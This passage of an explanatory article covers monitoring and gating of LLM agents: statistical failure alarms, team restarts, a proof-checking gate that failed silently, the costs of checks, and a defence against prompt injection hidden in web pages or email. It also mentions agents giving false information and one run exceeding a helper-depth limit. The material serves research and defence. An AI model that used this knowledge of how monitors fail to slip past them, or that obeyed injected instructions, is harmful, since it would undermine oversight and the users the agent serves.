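M_t = p_fail(S_1, …, S_t) / p_success(S_1, …, S_t)

S_1 to S_t are the checker's scores so far. The numerator is the probability of these scores in a run that fails, and the denominator is their probability in a run that succeeds. If M_t is 20, the scores are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

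If a developer knew both probabilities exactly, Ville's inequality would give the threshold. For any limit α, at most a share α of successful runs would reach M_t = 1/α, however many steps they took. An alarm at 20 would therefore interrupt no more than 5% of successful runs.

In practice, the developer has to estimate M_t from past runs, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore choose the threshold using a separate set of past runs. They record the highest value of M_t in each successful run and set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a share α of future successful runs will cross it. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, this takes at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. The guarantee also applies only if future runs resemble the past ones, so a developer who changes the agent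 or its tasks needs new data.

The researchers tested E-valuator on six sets of questions. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with the limit set at 40%.

| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's scores with a fixed threshold | 84% | 60% |
| Checker's scores with a threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught nearly as many failing runs as the fixed threshold, with about half the false alarms. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 28% of E-valuator's alarms would be mistaken, compared with 42% for the fixed threshold. But a 40% limit on false alarms is loose, and flagging 31% of successful runs would be too much for most uses.

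E-valuator can also save tokens by stopping runs that seem likely to fail. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this cut token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one in seven right answers. The other thresholds did worse, using more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Sadhuka and colleagues did not restart the stopped runs, which might have recovered some of the lost answers but used up the tokens saved.

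### Restarting a failing team

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested restarts in games where one agent's mistake can make the whole team fail. They call such an agent "rogue", but the term doesn't imply malice. In one game, one agent has a description of the culprit and another has descriptions of all the suspects. The first agent asks questions and then accuses a suspect, which ends the game.

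When an agent names a suspect, their monitor measures the model's uncertainty by how widely its probability is spread over the possible next tokens. It does not judge what the agents write. A simple classifier, trained on earlier games, uses this measure and the number of turns to estimate the team's chance of winning. If the chance is too low, the system deletes the conversation and the agents start again.

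When each agent's monitor was allowed one restart, the share of games won rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for Qwen2.5 72B. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama with 14 suspects and two restarts. In a version where all the agents had the same role, gains ranged from 4.1 to 7.0 points, and a second restart did not help.

The whole team of agents had to restart together. When only the agent that had triggered the monitor was reset, Qwen's success rate was 56.6%, compared with 59.8% without intervention. Presumably, the shared messages still contained the error and the agent read it again.

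Barbi and colleagues examined 50 of the monitor's alarms. In 48% an agent had given false information, in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect, and in 12% it had forgotten its role or something it had learned. They found no specific fault in the remaining 24%, which may have been false alarms. A false alarm does little harm here because the agents can replay the game from the start.

In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish, the agents can't put back fish they have caught, so the system could only delete the latest discussion and have the agents hold it again. This raised the share of games in which the stock survived from 35% to 55% with Qwen1.5 110B. The test had only 20 games, so the gain amounts to four games and could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, the stock survived in every game with or without the monitor, but the agents used it more efficiently with the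 monitor.

### When the gate itself fails

A system can also reject work because its checker has broken down. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, found this in their own system, which searches for proofs for an open mathematical problem. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find what share the adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians know that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. No program could check the proofs, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them.

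The system accepted a proof only if all three models approved it, and it recorded any technical error as a failure to approve. For ten of the twelve proofs that reached the verifiers, calls to Claude returned either an API error or nothing the program could read, so the system could not have accepted even a perfect proof. These failures looked the same as ordinary rejections in the stored record, and the runs finished normally without alerting anyone.

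Dropping the unanimity rule would not have been a good solution. Gemini approved three proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected, all of which gave 2/3 as the answer. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. No expert reviewed these proofs, but Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem, so the broken gate probably did not block a correct proof.

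They recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and reporting it immediately. The system could then rerun the verifier without changing the proof.

Another limit failed without warning. The system was supposed to stop agents from creating helpers more than five levels deep, but one run with Gemini reached 108 levels. A developer who relies on a retry limit should test it with every model the system uses.

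The rejections also affected later work through the system's memory, a library of lemmas (small results that later attempts can use). An extractor searched both the proofs and the verifiers' reviews for lemmas and kept only those stated and proved in the text. This works for a proof, but a verifier often states something in a review only to show where an argument goes wrong. One verifier pointed out that a calculation gave 4/9, not the 5/8 in the proof. The library stored this as a standalone result, without recording that it came from a criticism of a failed proof.

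Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. When agents consulted the library, 11.8% of the answers cited at least one of these 24. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this made later proofs worse, and some of the statements were true but useless. They suggest labelling each lemma with its origin or not taking lemmas from reviews. An agent that keeps a checker's objections in its context faces the same problem if a compaction summary keeps a statement but omits that the checker was refuting it.

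### What checking costs

Checking every action with a language model roughly doubles the number of model calls. In the earlier example, each step takes one call to propose an action, one to check it, and an average of 0.12 for retries. A 50-step task therefore takes 106 calls instead of 50. But more tasks succeed, so the average number of calls per successful task falls from about 650 to about 510.

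This comparison counts all calls equally and assumes that every run continues to the end and that someone notices a failure and starts again. Under these assumptions, checking saves calls only on tasks of about 38 steps or more. On shorter tasks, checking can still be worthwhile if a wrong action would do serious damage.

The measured overhead varies with the design. Restarts made Barbi and colleagues' games take 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns, which also delays the result. The proof search took 186 hours and cost $5,694 without approving anything, though most of that time and money went on the search itself.

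A developer can run fewer checks by checking only actions with side effects, such as sending a message, buying something or changing a file. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a system that protects agents from prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Temporary worker agents read the raw text and return only the fields that the main agent requested. A worker can call other tools, but a validator must approve any call that might have side effects. A language model sorts each set of tools once into those with side effects and those that only read, and treats unclear cases as having side effects.

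The validator receives the user's request and a list of tool calls, but none of the text that might contain an attack. If it refuses a call, another model removes anything resembling an instruction from the worker's text, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, the worker returns an error to the agent that created it.

On AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, the system reduced the share of successful attacks from 30.66% to 0.78% with GPT-4o-mini. Without attacks, the agent completed 64.36% of tasks, about the same as with no defence. Removing the step that cleans the text and restarts the worker lowered this to 57.66%. Since these runs contained no attacks, many of the refusals were probably false rejects that the worker could have recovered from with that step.

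The whole test used 3.25 million tokens with the defence and 0.82 million without it. The fourfold increase includes tokens used by the workers and the cleaning step, so the validator accounts for only part of it.

Selective checking protects against harmful actions better than it prevents ordinary mistakes. If ten of the 50 steps in the earlier example have side effects, checking just those takes about 61 calls but raises the chance of an error-free run only from 8% to 9%. The real benefit may be larger, because a check before a payment can also uncover a mistake the agent made while reading, as in the dinner example. Read-only actions can also do harm, since a request for a web page can carry private data in its address, so developers should classify tools by what they can reveal as well as what they can change.
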